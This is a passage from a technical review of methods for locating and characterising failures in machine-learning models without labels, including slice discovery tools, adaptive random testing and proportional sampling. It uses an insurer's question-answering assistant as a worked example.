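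### Does a trained model have a fault location?

An engineer can find a wrong rain adjustment in a braking program without running it, by comparing the number with the one in the specification. No specification covers the individual weights in a neural network. Another network could have completely different weights and be just as accurate, so a weight can't be wrong by itself the way a statement can.

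There are still reasons to treat suspicious neurons as causes. Guo and colleagues went beyond correlation by altering the neurons, and some errors disappeared on images that had not been used in the ranking. The suspicious neurons also gave better results than random ones in the retraining experiment. Some faults in networks also have a definite location. Hashemifar and colleagues list attacks in which someone modifies an operation inside a network so that it misbehaves under rare conditions. Such a network has an original operation to restore, much as the braking program does.

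The case against this approach is stronger for ordinary mistakes. Reversing the suspicious neurons barely reduced errors on ordinary film reviews, and reversing larger numbers of neurons in the image classifiers made them much worse. Eniser and colleagues say that finding a single defective neuron has limited value because many neurons contribute to a network's answer, so DeepFault selects a set of them. But as the set grows, so does the number of correct answers that depend on it.

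A neuron may also score highly because of a fault elsewhere. Suppose the insurer's language model was trained on hardly any examples about empty houses. It may then answer questions about them as if the houses were occupied, using neurons that work well for most customers. Those neurons would be active in many wrong answers and score highly, but the fault is the missing training examples and none of the neurons is defective. Hashemifar and colleagues add that a misclassification doesn't necessarily indicate a bug.

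Suspicious neurons are therefore best treated as candidates to test. A convincing experiment would change them, change an equal number of random neurons in the same layer for comparison, use fresh inputs like those users send, and count the right answers that become wrong. The two experiments by Guo and colleagues each did part of this. One changed the suspicious neurons but had no random comparison, and the other had the comparison but used the neurons only to generate training images.

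Locating the faulty component is more useful to the insurer than locating the faulty neurons, because its engineers can replace a component and see what happens. If supplying the right clause by hand stops the contradictions about flooding, they should work on the search component. If the contradictions continue, the language model or the filter is at fault, and comparing the answers before and after filtering will show which. Even if the language model is at fault, the engineers may not need to look inside it. Terragni points out that a team can sometimes deal with a violation by refining the prompt, adding guardrails or filtering the output in the surrounding software. If that fails, the model may need further training on the questions it gets wrong. The engineers have to identify those questions to choose the training examples, but they don't need to know which neurons were active.

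## Finding the groups of inputs where violations concentrate

A list of past violations is not enough to choose training examples, because customers will rarely type the same questions again. The insurer's engineers need a description that also covers future questions, such as "questions about flooding under policies sold before 2015". Machine-learning researchers call the search for such descriptions *slice discovery*.

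A useful slice must have a clearly higher violation rate than average, be large enough to matter and be possible to describe. It's easy to meet some of these conditions at the expense of the others. The set of all violated groups has a violation rate of 100 percent, but its members may have nothing else in common. The full dataset is large and easy to describe, but its violation rate is only average. Slice discovery methods differ mainly in how they balance the three conditions and where they get the descriptions.

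### Using violations in place of labelled errors

Researchers designed most of these methods for labelled data. They start from a table with one row per input and a column recording how wrong the model was. Without labels, testers can use one row per metamorphic group instead, containing the attributes of the group's source input and a 1 for a violation or a 0 for a satisfied check. Some methods then run unchanged, but others also use labels in other steps and need modification. Developers tested these methods on labelled errors, so how well they perform on violations is largely unknown.

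The search now looks for inconsistency, which may be concentrated in different places from errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 30 percent of questions about subsidence but usually repeats the mistake on the paraphrase, so only a tenth of these errors cause a violation. It is wrong on 10 percent of questions about theft, and half of these errors cause a violation. The search then ranks theft as the worse topic, because its violation rate is 5 percent, compared with 3 percent for subsidence. Such differences are plausible, because the share of wrong answers that came with a violation also varied between tasks in the tests by Cho and colleagues.

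A violation flag is also less informative than the error measures many methods use, which distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake. Testers can recover some of that information by deriving several follow-ups from each source input and recording the share whose outputs disagree with the source's output.

### Searching combinations of attributes

If testers have recorded attributes for every input, they can search for combinations of attribute values with high error rates. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) presents an early tool for this, SliceFinder. It scores each group of inputs, or slice, by its *effect size*, the difference between the model's average loss inside and outside the slice, scaled by how much the losses vary. Slices with similar average losses can have different effect sizes, because effect size also depends on the loss for everyone else. In an example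 with census data, the model does worse for men than for women. Its average loss for people in professional occupations is about the same as for men, but the effect size for professionals is much smaller.

SliceFinder examines single attributes first, then pairs and larger combinations, until it has found as many slices as the user requested. To qualify, a slice must exceed a minimum effect size and pass a statistical test. The tool skips any slice inside a broader one that already qualifies. This keeps the results simple, but Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that it may hide the slices with the largest errors.

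The insurer's assistant shows how this could happen. Suppose testers run 2,000 metamorphic groups and 100 violate their relation:

| Slice | Groups | Violated | Violation rate | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 0 |
| About flooding | 400 | 60 | 15% | 1.70 |
| Policy sold before 2015 | 500 | 65 | 13% | 1.37 |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 50% | 7.60 |

If "about flooding" qualifies by itself, SliceFinder reports it and skips the combination. The engineers might then retrain the assistant on flooding in general. But only 10 of the 300 flooding groups with newer policies are violated, a below-average rate of 3 percent.

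SliceLine, the tool that Sagadeeva and Boehm developed, has no such rule. It gives every slice a score:

score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of rows, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the importance of a high error rate relative to a large slice. The table uses α = 0.95. For the combination of flooding and older policies, the calculation is:

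0.95 × (50/5 − 1) − 0.05 × (2,000/100 − 1) = 8.55 − 0.95 = 7.60

The full dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score higher. By default, a slice must also contain at least 32 rows or 1 percent of the data, whichever is more.

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe α = 0.5 as balanced, and their published algorithm lists it as the default, but no slice can score above 0 at that setting. A slice's error rate can be at most n / slice size times the average, which happens when the slice contains every error in the dataset. At α = 0.5 the second term therefore always cancels or outweighs the first. The combination of flooding and older policies, for example, would score −5. The search returns nothing unless users set α higher.

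Any such search faces a large number of combinations, since 20 yes-or-no attributes already allow more than a million. SliceLine is still guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices because it can rule out many combinations without counting their rows. Adding a condition to a slice can never increase its size or its number of errors, so if a slice is too small, every narrower slice inside it is too. But the error *rate* can rise, as it does when flooding is combined with older policies, so the tool can't discard a slice just because its rate is modest.

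SliceLine instead calculates the highest score a combination could reach, given the sizes and error counts of the broader slices that contain it. Suppose 300 of the groups include a greeting such as "hello", and 4 of those are violated. Any narrower slice with a greeting has at most 4 violations and at least 32 groups, so it can't score higher than −0.98. The tool can drop the greeting and every combination that includes it. Once it has found as many slices as the user wants, it also drops any combination that can't beat the lowest-scoring of them.

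SliceLine accepts any non-negative number as the error, so a violation flag can serve as the error without changes to the method. Its main limitation is that it can only combine recorded attributes. For example, the insurer knows when it sold each policy, but it may have no record of whether a question describes one event or two.

### Grouping inputs by similarity

Photographs and free text often come with no useful attributes. Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often make errors on patients without a drain, who may not have received treatment yet. A hospital would want to know about this slice, but its records may not show which X-rays include a drain.

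*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding such slices from the images themselves. The method first converts each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs have similar lists. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which also gives similar embeddings to a picture and a phrase describing it.

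Domino then divides the inputs into groups with a *mixture model*. This assumes that each input came from one of several groups, and looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable. It maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where i runs over the inputs and j over the groups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of inputs in group j. The other three factors are the probabilities that a member of the group has the embedding zᵢ, the correct label yᵢ and the model's prediction ŷᵢ. Because the label and the prediction both count, the groups tend to separate different kinds of error, such as missed collapsed lungs and false alarms.

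The exponent γ controls how much the kind of error matters compared with similarity. Suppose the model misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray whose embedding is equally typical of two groups of the same size. In group A, 90 percent of the X-rays show a collapsed lung and the model predicts "no" for 80 percent. In group B, both figures are 50 percent. If γ is 0, the X-ray is equally likely to belong to either group. If γ is 1, the odds favour group A by 0.9 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 to 1. If γ is 10, the odds are about 39,000 to 1, so a moderate difference in similarity would hardly matter.

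To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's inputs and subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew of a slice, or group of inputs, on which the model did badly. They created these slices by making one type of input rare in the training data, by making an irrelevant attribute coincide with the label, or by corrupting some of the labels. They report that Domino identified only 36 percent of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first as a description of the slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of slice.

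Embeddings taken from inside the tested image classifier worked nearly 15 percentage points worse than those from separate models, so testers without access to a model's internals may lose little. Labels were harder to do without, because for slices caused by an irrelevant attribute, sorting photographs by their combination of label and prediction worked better than the mixture model, and that sorting requires labels.

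### Removing the labels from the grouping

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, dropped the label from Domino's formula, leaving

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The grouping then needs only the inputs and the model's predictions, so a hospital could apply it to new scans before anyone has made a diagnosis. The researchers formed 15 groups from one set of images and assigned separate test images to those groups.

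They first planted a problem in a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They added two artificial marks to some of the training images, a hospital tag in a corner and bright vertical lines. Depending on the experiment, each mark appeared on 60, 70 or 80 percent of the images with an enlarged heart and on 40, 30 or 20 percent of the others, respectively, so the classifier could learn to rely on the marks. In the test images, the marks were unrelated to the diagnosis.

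The researchers treated the lines as a known attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing accuracy on images with and without lines missed the much larger differences caused by the tag. The grouping method had no information about either mark, but its groups captured those differences. At least one of its groups matched none of the planted groups. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that unknown features of the original X-rays also affected accuracy.

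They then used images without artificial marks and compared the discovered groups with groups based on recorded attributes such as age and sex. For chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups on which the classifier's accuracy was below 60 percent, compared with around 90 percent for most groups. None of the groups based on the 20 recorded attributes had accuracy that low. For photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, of which the classifier got only 5 percent right.

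The researchers grouped the inputs without labels but needed labels to calculate all these accuracies. They also used the recorded attributes to choose γ, increasing it until just before the groups became much more mixed. A hospital with no labels would get 15 groups without knowing which had 60 percent accuracy.

One solution is to label a sample from each group. Labelling 40 images in each of 15 groups takes 600 labels, which would usually be enough to tell 60 percent accuracy from 90 percent. The X-ray test set had 22,281 labelled images. Another solution is to compare violation rates between groups, for example by checking whether cropping the edge of an image changes the diagnosis. This might not have exposed the skin lesion group, because a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer tends to pass such checks. Given its accuracy on that group, the classifier must have called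 at least 680 of the 721 benign lesions malignant.

The comparison with recorded attributes also favours the discovered groups, because the formula that defines them includes the model's predictions. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so a group of lesions classified as malignant will probably be mostly false alarms, whatever the lesions look like. In the X-ray experiment, the predictions were probabilities, so the method could group cases with uncertain predictions, where accuracy would be low even if the images had nothing else in common. Bissoto and colleagues do not report a comparison with groups based on predictions alone, which would show how much the images contribute.

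The skin lesion groups shared visual features, such as colour and size. The X-ray groups did not match the recorded attributes well, so it's unclear what the weak ones had in common. A hospital can use the X-ray groups to identify scans that need a second look, but not necessarily to decide what kind of scans to collect for retraining.

### Making groups easier to describe

Later methods try to produce groups that people can recognise. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure how closely the members of a slice resemble each other. Their method, MCSD, links each input to its nearest neighbours by embedding. A slice is *compact* if its members have many links to each other. MCSD then maximises errors and compactness together:

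Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly input i belongs to the slice. The user sets the maximum size of the slice and λ, which controls how much compactness matters.

A tester could use a violation flag as the loss. Suppose the slice is limited to three questions. One candidate has three violated questions with no links between them. Another has two violated questions and one satisfied one, with six links because each is a near neighbour of the other two. If λ is 1, the unrelated questions score 3 and the similar ones score 2 + 6 = 8. If λ is 0.1, the unrelated questions still score 3, but the similar ones score 2 + (0.1 × 6) = 2.6. Raising λ can therefore produce a slice that is easier to describe but includes some satisfied checks.

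Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with Domino in 886 settings with known slices. They took the ten inputs that each method placed most confidently in its slice and calculated the share that belonged to the known slice:

| Cause of the errors | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant attribute coincides with label | 36% | 47% |
| Rare type of input | 53% | 61% |
| Corrupted labels | 52% | 61% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but this is weaker evidence, because compactness is part of what it maximises.

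The method also works on text. Yu and colleagues applied it to a classifier that recognised 61 percent of toxic online comments, and found a slice in which it recognised only 25 percent. They asked ChatGPT to compare ten comments from the slice with ten toxic comments in general. ChatGPT described the ten from the slice as critical of conservatism and supportive of marginalised groups, and Yu and colleagues broadly agreed after reading them. Ten comments are a small sample, though, and a language model can probably find some difference between any two lists.

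In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that descriptions from a separate language model may not reflect why the tested model failed. They instead use models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then base their answer on those concepts alone. CB-SLICE groups the inputs that the model got wrong by their predicted concepts. It describes each group by the concepts that, if changed, would most affect whether an input belongs to the group.

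In one experiment, a model had to add two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a group of inputs where the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so answered 5 instead of 6. This explanation is more useful than a list of misread images. Across four datasets and two ways of training, 78 to 100 percent of CB-SLICE's top ten inputs belonged to the known slices, matching or beating the other methods.

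CB-SLICE requires a special type of model, along with labels for both the answers and the concepts, so it would be hard to apply to a ready-made language model. It also groups only the errors, which shows what they have in common but not how often the model fails on similar inputs. For example, one group consisted of land birds, often in front of a lake, that a model mistook for water birds. But the model was right about roughly 80 percent of the land birds in front of water. Konforti and colleagues attribute the errors to the background combined with a wrong prediction of the bird's size. Testers who group only violations should also count the satisfied checks on similar inputs, so that they can calculate a failure rate.

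Another approach starts with a description of a possible group. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to object detection and segmentation, the tasks of finding objects in a picture and tracing their outlines. A single picture can contain both correct and incorrect detections, so GH-ESD examines each object separately. A language model uses general knowledge and descriptions of the images to generate conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which can process both images and text, estimates how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves.

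The test of GH-ESD used errors from several models on about 12,000 images. Experts defined 42 kinds of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. For object detection, an average of 73 percent of GH-ESD's top ten objects belonged to the known slice, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2, which searches combinations of short tags. GH-ESD proposed 102 slices, of which 74 percent were relevant to a known failure, while HiBug2 proposed 3,666, of which 36 percent were relevant. A sentence can express a relationship that separate tags for two objects would not capture, such as a rubbish container that looks like a truck.

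However, the benchmark was easier than real data because it contained no unexplained errors. The researchers had replaced the models' outputs with correct answers wherever an error did not belong to one of the defined failures. GH-ESD's test for a rising error rate could also detect a trend that arose by chance, because it sorts the objects by fit, calculates the trend within many short stretches and keeps only the steepest. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation and got almost the same results.

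Testers of the insurer's assistant could adapt this approach by asking a language model to suggest conditions such as "the question describes two events". They could then have it rate how well each question fits each condition, and check whether violations become more common as the ratings rise. This could reveal patterns that nobody thought to record, although the language model may also fail to suggest the relevant conditions.

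### Maps of the input space

Domino's groups depend on the tested model's predictions, so they can change whenever the model does. A team that wants to compare versions needs groups that stay the same. TOPOMAP, De Vita and colleagues' method, forms such groups from the inputs without the model's predictions, and uses labels only to set the number of clusters. It converts the inputs into embeddings and clusters them in several different ways. For each clustering, it trains a neural network to recognise which cluster an input belongs to, then measures how well the network separates the two clusters it separates least well. It keeps the clustering with the highest score on this measure.

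An older method, DeepHyperion, also divides the input space, but people have to choose, define and measure the features for every new kind of input. For handwritten digits, the features might be brightness and slant. These form the axes of a grid, so each cell has an obvious description, such as "faint and strongly slanted". TOPOMAP avoids this work, but a person has to look at the clusters to find out what their members have in common. In one case, its clusters separated pictures of horses by whether the background was dark, white or outdoors.

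De Vita and colleagues tested whether the inputs that expose a fault lie close together on the map. They used models with deliberately introduced faults and counted a fault as exposed if the faulty model performed significantly worse than the original over 20 training runs of each. For each fault, they ranked the clusters by the share of inputs that the faulty model got wrong more often than the original. They then added clusters in that order until the fault was exposed. For comparison, they drew random sets of inputs of the same size:

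| Task | Inputs needed, average per fault | Random sets that exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.5% | 42% |
| Small photographs | 5.0% | 74% |
| Speaker recognition | 3.6% | 49% |
| News topics | 10.1% | 41% |
| Steering angles | 30.3% | 88% |
| Direction of gaze | 4.0% | 99% |
| **Average** | **9.3%** | **65%** |

The paper summarises this as a 100 percent chance of exposing a fault with 9 percent of the inputs, compared with 65 percent for random selection. But the 9 percent is an average over separate selections for each fault, so no single set of inputs exposed them all. The 100 percent was guaranteed because the researchers kept adding clusters until they exposed the fault. They also used labels to decide which clusters to add first. A tester who doesn't know the right answers can't do this, so the experiment doesn't show that 9 percent of inputs would be enough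 in practice. It does suggest that failures concentrate in parts of the map for some tasks, such as digits and news topics. For gaze direction, random inputs did almost as well.

The same few clusters often exposed many different faults. For digits, the most frequently selected cluster was chosen for 68 percent of the faults. Some inputs are probably hard to learn whatever is wrong with the training, so finding a failure region may reveal little about the fault behind it.

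The comparison with DeepHyperion is fairer because the researchers selected its cells in the same way, but it covers only handwritten digits. An average of 96 percent of the inputs in TOPOMAP's selections helped expose the fault, compared with 88 percent for DeepHyperion. These selections seem to have been tiny. If their reported sizes are percentages of the 10,000 test images, TOPOMAP's contained about three images and DeepHyperion's four or five, which is hardly enough to describe a region. In another test, which measured how well the maps separated misclassified digits from the rest, each method did better for three of six models. TOPOMAP's main advantage is therefore that it saves work.

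The insurer could build such a map from past customer questions and record the violation rate in each region. After changing the assistant, the engineers can rerun the checks and see where the rate has risen or fallen. They can also add new questions to the map, which would show whether customers have started asking about something the tests barely cover.

### Generating new inputs

These methods can only find failures that are present in the data. If the logs contain only two questions about a burst water tank under a policy from 2012, no method can reliably show whether the assistant handles such questions badly. Rare kinds of input also affect the violation rates for larger groups, which is a separate sampling problem.

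Testers can instead write new inputs where they have little data. FailureAtlas does this for models that generate images from text. It combines concepts into new prompts and searches for the smallest combinations that make the model fail. Small combinations are easy to describe. Because the search creates its own examples, it doesn't depend on which prompts users typed.

The insurer could combine topics, policy years and phrasings in the same way, then have a language model write the questions and use metamorphic relations to check the answers. It should test the most common combinations first, because searching unusual ones can produce many failures that no customer would encounter. Testers can also use generated questions as the fresh data they need to confirm a slice found in the logs.

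## How uneven failures across inputs distort the results

A region's violation rate depends on both the model and how the testers measured the rate. They may have tried too few inputs from the region, or used a check that works poorly there. A ranking of suspects can also change with how many satisfied checks the testers kept. How the failures are arranged among the inputs determines which ways of choosing tests will find them.

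### Blocks, strips and points

In 1996 Chan, Chen and colleagues sorted failures into three patterns. In a *block* pattern, the failing inputs fill one or a few compact regions, in a *strip* pattern they form a narrow band, and in a *point* pattern they are scattered. A chart could plot the insurer's questions by amount claimed and policy limit. If the assistant mishandles medium-sized claims under policies with low limits, the failures form a block. If it goes wrong whenever the claim is close to the limit, they form a diagonal strip. If it misreads the digit 7, they are scattered across the chart.

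In conventional programs, failing inputs seem to form mostly blocks and strips. Chen, Tse and Yu explain in *Proportional sampling strategy* (2001) that a mistake in a program condition, such as a comparison with the wrong limit, typically causes a strip. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) cites a study by Bishop in which the large majority of faults caused continuous failure regions with sharp edges.

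The pattern determines whether it helps to spread tests out. Suppose customers claim whole-dollar amounts up to $10,000, and the assistant fails on a tenth of them. (The insurer's figures here and below are invented.) If testers pick n amounts at random and the failure rate is θ, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

For ten tests, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent.

Suppose they instead pick one amount at random from each thousand dollars. If the failures form a block from $4,300 to $5,300, they fill 70 percent of the fifth thousand and 30 percent of the sixth. The tests in those two ranges both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so the chance of finding a failure rises to 79 percent. But if the assistant fails on every amount ending in 7, a tenth of each thousand fails, and the chance is 65 percent, the same as without spreading the tests out.

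*Adaptive random testing* applies the same idea to inputs that are hard to divide into equal parts. At each step, the tester draws several random candidates and runs the one whose nearest previous test is farthest away. The 2001 paper by Chen and colleagues reports an experiment with 12 programs. For nine of them, this method needed far fewer tests than random selection to find the first failure, with reductions of up to 50 percent. In the other three, the failures formed point patterns, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

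Spreading tests out works best when failures are rare, the inputs have few dimensions, and the failures fill a small number of compact regions. In *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) warn that in other conditions it can perform no better than random testing, or even perform worse. They also found that most of the evidence comes from simple cases. Of 73 simulation studies with numeric inputs, 96 percent used two dimensions, and each number of dimensions above four was used in at most four studies.

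Customers' questions vary in many more ways than that. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight features with five possible values each give more than 390,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying them all would take more than 20 days.

It's also hard to measure how far apart two texts are. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a date is valid. By most measures that compare characters, "2019-01-31" is closer to "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24". But the program is likely to behave differently on "2019-01-3X", because the other two are valid dates. Similarly, adding "not" to a question about flood cover changes only a few letters but can reverse its meaning.

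### What is known about the shape of a model's failures

The evidence on whether neural network failures cluster is mixed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that misclassified natural inputs are sparse, while adversarial ones are everywhere. But that argument is about a space defined by neuron activity, and inputs scattered in that space could still share an obvious feature. The 2021 paper also notes that many wrong predictions usually share a cause.

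The clusters that De Vita and colleagues selected to expose planted faults show how much the pattern of failures varies by task. In the selected clusters of handwritten digits, an average of 25 percent of the inputs were ones that the faulty model got wrong more often than the original did, compared with 8.5 percent in random sets of the same size. For small photographs, the figures were 57 and 48 percent. The selected clusters were bound to have somewhat higher shares than the random sets, because De Vita and colleagues chose them for that reason. Even so, the failures on digits look fairly concentrated, while those on photographs seem to be spread over most of the map.

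Results vary for language models as well. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 46 prompt templates, or instructions with blanks for the user's input. They ordered the inputs so that each new one was far from those already run, and scored each order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50. The best measure of distance averaged 7.24 points above random, but its results ranged from 34.3 points above random on a task about following directions to 14.3 points below on logic puzzles with three objects.

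Even within a single task, on adjective order, the choice of distance measure made a large difference. Random selection scored 48.8, a distance based on how well two texts compress together scored 64.6, and a distance based on their meaning scored 36.5. The inputs and the model were the same, so failures that are easy to find with one measure may be hard to find with another.

The method tends to choose unusual inputs first, so it will score high whenever unusual inputs fail more often, even if the failures don't form a block. It can also score low when they do form a block, because after finding one failure there it moves away and leaves the others until later. This is sensible if one example is enough to expose a fault, but less so if testers want to map a failure region. Yoon and colleagues therefore suggest measuring distance only from inputs that the model handled correctly, so that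 the search can return to places where it found failures. They used known right answers to identify the correctly handled inputs. Testers without labels could use satisfied groups instead, though some of these will contain consistent mistakes.

The study by Sorokin and colleagues gives stronger evidence that inputs similar to a failing input tend to fail too. They ran more than a million tests on language model applications, including an in-car assistant that recommends restaurants and other places. Their search describes each request by features such as topic, politeness and spelling mistakes. It recombines and changes the features of the requests that got the worst responses, and a language model turns the new features into text. The search found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly all of the 18 configurations, which would be unlikely if failures were scattered at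 random among the combinations of features. But language models also judged the responses, so some groups of similar requests that appeared to fail may have been misjudged.

This kind of search tends to keep returning to the same few types of failure. Sorokin and colleagues added a reward for requests that differ from earlier failures, and regularly replaced requests that had not caused a failure. The modified search found fewer failures but more types of failure in all five systems they tested. An insurer that wants to know what kinds of question cause trouble should prefer the modified search. Neither version shows how often each kind of question fails. If a search finds 500 failures about flooding and 5 about theft, it may have tried mostly questions about flooding.

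### Failures in rare regions

Suppose 1 percent of customers' questions are about houses that have stood empty, and 40 percent of the checks on these questions end in a violation. A random test has a 0.4 percent chance of producing one of these violations. In 300 random tests, the insurer should expect 1.2 of them, but the chance of seeing none is 0.996³⁰⁰, or 30 percent. To collect 20, which might be enough to look for a pattern, it would need about 5,000 random tests. If it could pick out questions about empty houses in advance, it would need only about 50 tests.

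Testers who can sort questions by topic can divide their 300 tests in several ways. *Proportional sampling* gives each topic the same share of the tests as it has of the traffic. Testers can also give every topic the same number of tests. The table compares these plans for ten topics, the smallest of which is empty houses.

| Plan | Tests on empty houses | Expected violations there | Chance of seeing none |
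|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 3 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Proportional | exactly 3 | 1.2 | 22% |
| Equal numbers per topic | 30 | 12 | less than 1 in a million |

Proportional sampling helps a little because it rules out the unlucky samples with only one or two questions about empty houses, or none. Its main advantage is a guarantee. Chen and Yu proved that it is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, and that no other way of dividing the tests between regions can promise this. (The proof measures a region by its number of possible inputs and draws them with equal probability, but the same arithmetic works for shares of traffic.)

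Running an equal number of tests on each topic gives no such guarantee. Suppose the failures are instead in the largest topic, which has 55 percent of the traffic and a violation rate of 1 percent. Proportional sampling runs 165 tests on that topic and has an 81 percent chance of finding a violation, while equal allocation runs only 30 and has a 26 percent chance.

Proportional sampling is guaranteed only to do no worse than random testing, and the gains are often small. The 2001 paper by Chen and colleagues describes a test of one version, which divides the inputs into equal regions and runs one test in each. This version was up to 27 percent more effective than random testing, and about 7.5 percent more effective on average.

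Very small regions need separate treatment, because their proportional share may be less than one test. The same paper recommends first giving every region one test, then adding each further test to the region with the fewest tests for its size. One test in every region makes the chance of finding a failure at least as high as the failure rate in the worst region. For the insurer, that would be at least 40 percent with ten tests. The 40 percent figure depends on empty houses having their own topic. If those questions were mixed into a much larger topic, the worst region's failure rate would be far lower.

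A practical plan is to run a modest number of tests on every topic, then more on the topics that look bad. But the combined results no longer show how often customers meet a problem. Suppose the violation rate is 2 percent in each of the other nine topics. With 30 tests per topic, the insurer should expect about 17 violations in 300 tests, or 5.8 percent. The rate for customers' actual questions is

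0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.4%

Both figures are correct, but the first is an average over topics and the second is an average over questions. The second is the one needed to judge whether the assistant is good enough for customers in general, and testers can calculate it from any sampling plan if they know each topic's share of the traffic. Deciding what to repair requires the separate rates, because neither average shows the 40 percent rate.

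Padilla faced a similar choice in a study of geocoders. The records covered 32,019 deliveries to 24,501 different coordinates, since neighbours in a block of flats might share one. Padilla tested each coordinate once, so the results describe places rather than deliveries. Testing a coordinate again would have returned the same result and given crowded buildings more weight.

The mix of urban and rural addresses can also greatly change how reliable the same software appears. None of the three geocoders found a street address for 1.4 percent of the urban coordinates and 18.4 percent of the rural ones. If those rates applied elsewhere, a delivery company with 90 percent urban addresses would get no result from any of the three for 3.1 percent of its addresses, while a company with 90 percent rural addresses would get none for 16.7 percent.

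Software testers have long disagreed about whether to weight tests by expected use. Weighting by use makes testers more likely to find the faults that users will meet most often. But developers often don't know how people will use a new product, and use changes over time. Some researchers also argue that software should cope with unusual events however rarely they happen. An insurer with a year of logs has a good estimate of its traffic, so not knowing how people will use the product is less of a problem. But a flood could still make a rare topic the most common one overnight.

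Traffic also doesn't measure the cost of a mistake. The 2001 paper describes work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who allocated tests in proportion to a region's traffic multiplied by the cost of a failure there. They showed that this allocation best limits the possible cost of remaining failures when testing finds none. If a wrong answer about an empty house costs 20 times as much as any other, that topic should get 20 of every 119 tests, or about 50 of the 300.

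### When satisfied checks far outnumber violations

Most checks on a reasonably good model hold, so testers usually have many more satisfied groups than violated ones. *Impacts of test suite's class imbalance on spectrum-based fault localization techniques* (2013) found that this *class imbalance* can worsen the ranking of suspects for metamorphic slices of conventional programs. Rankings based on ordinary slices and known test results show the same pattern, so metamorphic relations aren't the cause.

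Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the insurer has 20 violated groups and 1,800 satisfied ones. To save space, it keeps every violated group but only one in ten of the satisfied ones. Two suspects occur in the following numbers of groups:

| Suspect | Violated (of 20) | Satisfied, sample kept (of 180) | Satisfied, all (of 1,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 300 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 50 |

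The sample has the same proportions as the full set, so it should lead to the same conclusion. With Ochiai, it doesn't:

| Formula | A, sample | B, sample | A, all | B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Jaccard | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Tarantula | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Suspect A's Ochiai score is 20/√(20 × 50) with the sample and 20/√(20 × 320) with all the groups. The number of groups containing A grows from 50 to 320, while the number containing B grows only from 15 to 60, so A's score falls further. The two scores are equal at 360 satisfied groups. Beyond that, B ranks first, even though the suspects' relationship to the violations has not changed.

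Tarantula gives the same scores both times because it depends only on shares, which are the same in the sample and the full set. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. If a single faulty statement caused all 20 violations, it must have run in all 20 groups, so it can't be B. Ochiai's ranking is then right with the sample and wrong with the full set, and Tarantula's is wrong both times. If the program has two faults, B could well be one of them.

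Testers can stop the scores from depending on storage by giving violated and satisfied groups the same total weight. If each violated group counts 90 times, each class totals 1,800, and Ochiai gives A 0.93 and B 0.69 on both the full set and the sample (with its own weights).

No weighting can make up for having too few violated groups. Suppose half of all groups contain a greeting that is unrelated to the violations. If there are only two violated groups, there is a one in four chance that both contain a greeting, which would make it seem a likely cause. If there are 20, the chance that all of them do is about one in a million. When satisfied groups far outnumber violated ones, there are often few violations to learn from, and this affects Tarantula as much as any other formula.

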